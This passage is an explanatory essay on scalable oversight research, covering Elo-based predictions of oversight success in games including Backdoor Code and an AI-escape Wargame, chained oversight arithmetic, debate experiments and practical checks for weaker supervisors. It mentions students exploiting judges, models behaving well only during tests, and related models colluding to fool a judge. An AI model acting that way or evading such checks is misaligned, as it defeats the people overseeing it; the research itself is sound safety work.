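Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight changes as the gap between the two sides grows. They measured the gap with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A model's general rating came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. The team also rated each model in four games, once as the guard that oversees and once as the opponent that tries to defeat oversight:

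guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − guard's rating) / 400))

A guard has a 50% chance if its rating in the game equals its opponent's, and a 9% chance if it is 400 points behind. General ability differs from skill at a particular game, so the team fitted a line relating the two for each role. The next table shows the predicted success of oversight when the opponent's *general* rating is 400 points higher.

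| Game | What the guard must do | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden saboteur in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

A judge guessing at random would be right half the time in Debate, which helps make it look by far the safest. More encouragingly, judges with higher general ratings did better in Debate, while debaters with higher ratings were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, being stronger helped opponents more than guards, mainly because stronger opponents more often produced a working backdoor.

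The predictions allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Suppose guards have a 400-point advantage over opponents of equal general ability, and skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability. Overseeing an opponent 400 points stronger in one step then succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, overall success falls to 52%, because every step is another chance to fail. If the game favours the opponent at equal general ability, a single step gives the best odds.

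The same multiplication would apply to a series of students if each coached the next. The percentages don't apply to a small specialist that has passed its coach on one task, because the coach may still have far greater general ability. The opponents in these games followed instructions to deceive, but Engels and colleagues did not train them against the guards. Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that such training would make them harder to oversee.

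### Practice for supervising systems beyond human ability

Experiments with coaches and judges are useful practice because researchers can hide the correct answers from the supervisor, then use them to measure the result. Without those answers, Kenton and colleagues would have seen only a reward that kept rising. Failures are especially informative, since Arcadia Alignment argues that if debate training can't improve accuracy on questions with checkable answers, it almost certainly won't on questions without them.

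The arrangement may also resemble future practice. In a post about the Google DeepMind experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that they expect current models to judge the training of the next generation, because a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens and people can't read that much fast enough. People would write the rules of the debate and audit the results. If that happens, a small gap between two related models is the realistic case to study.

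The opposing view is that these experiments leave out the hard case. A critic can point to the error in a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, but a research plan may have no agreed answer and may fail because of an assumption that nobody questioned. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers it unclear whether debate, iterated amplification and similar methods work for such research tasks. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their judge and student had similar designs and training, whereas a person overseeing a superhuman system might face different kinds of failure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) states that no leading AI company has been documented using such oversight methods in production.

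When a small student, such as an 8-billion-parameter agent, outperforms its coach at one task, people still understand the work, and its developers can usually check whether the task succeeded. Coaching experiments can therefore measure how quickly a judge fails once the student passes it, which kinds of errors the student exploits, and whether a critic delays the failure. They can't show that the same remedies would work on a system whose successes nobody can recognise, or on one that deliberately behaves well during tests, so a remedy's failure in these experiments deserves more weight than its success.

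### Checks that remain when the coach falls behind

The most direct check is to compare a random sample of the student's work with ground truth, which might come from an expert's review or from waiting for the real outcome. If 20% of 400 sampled answers are wrong, the estimated error rate has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. A sample of that size can reveal a large fall in accuracy while the coach's scores rise, but not the 2-point difference that the critic made to peak accuracy in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. The sampled answers must stay out of training, or the student may learn to do well only on work like the sample. For tasks beyond human ability, the cases that people can check may be easier than the rest.

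Some warning signs can be detected without knowing the correct answers. Li and colleagues recommend tracking how long agents' answers are and how often the agents use tools. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge's evaluations shrank to a sixth of their original length, which anyone monitoring the run could have noticed.

Independent critics can help, but Elasky and colleagues advise first testing, on the intended kind of task, whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. A critic from a different model family is preferable because related models may miss the same errors. Every pairing in their study used models from a single family. A copy of the student may be the only critic able to follow the student's work, but it is also the riskiest, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that models already working against their overseers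 could cooperate to fool the judge.

Testing each category separately catches damage that an average hides. At the end of MAPPA's data-science training, for example, the team's overall gain hid its lost progress on classification. Damage to a rarer category is easier to miss. If a category makes up 2% of the work and the student's success on it drops from 90% to 10%, the overall average falls by only 1.6 points. A random sample of 400 answers would contain only about eight from that category, so each category needs its own sample.

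The categories are hard to choose because the damage can appear where nobody expects it, as with the capitals of former states in Yue and Vance's experiments. Developers can look for candidate categories by giving the student the same large set of tasks before and after training and grouping the answers that changed. They can do this without knowing the correct answers, and save the expensive checking for the groups that changed most.
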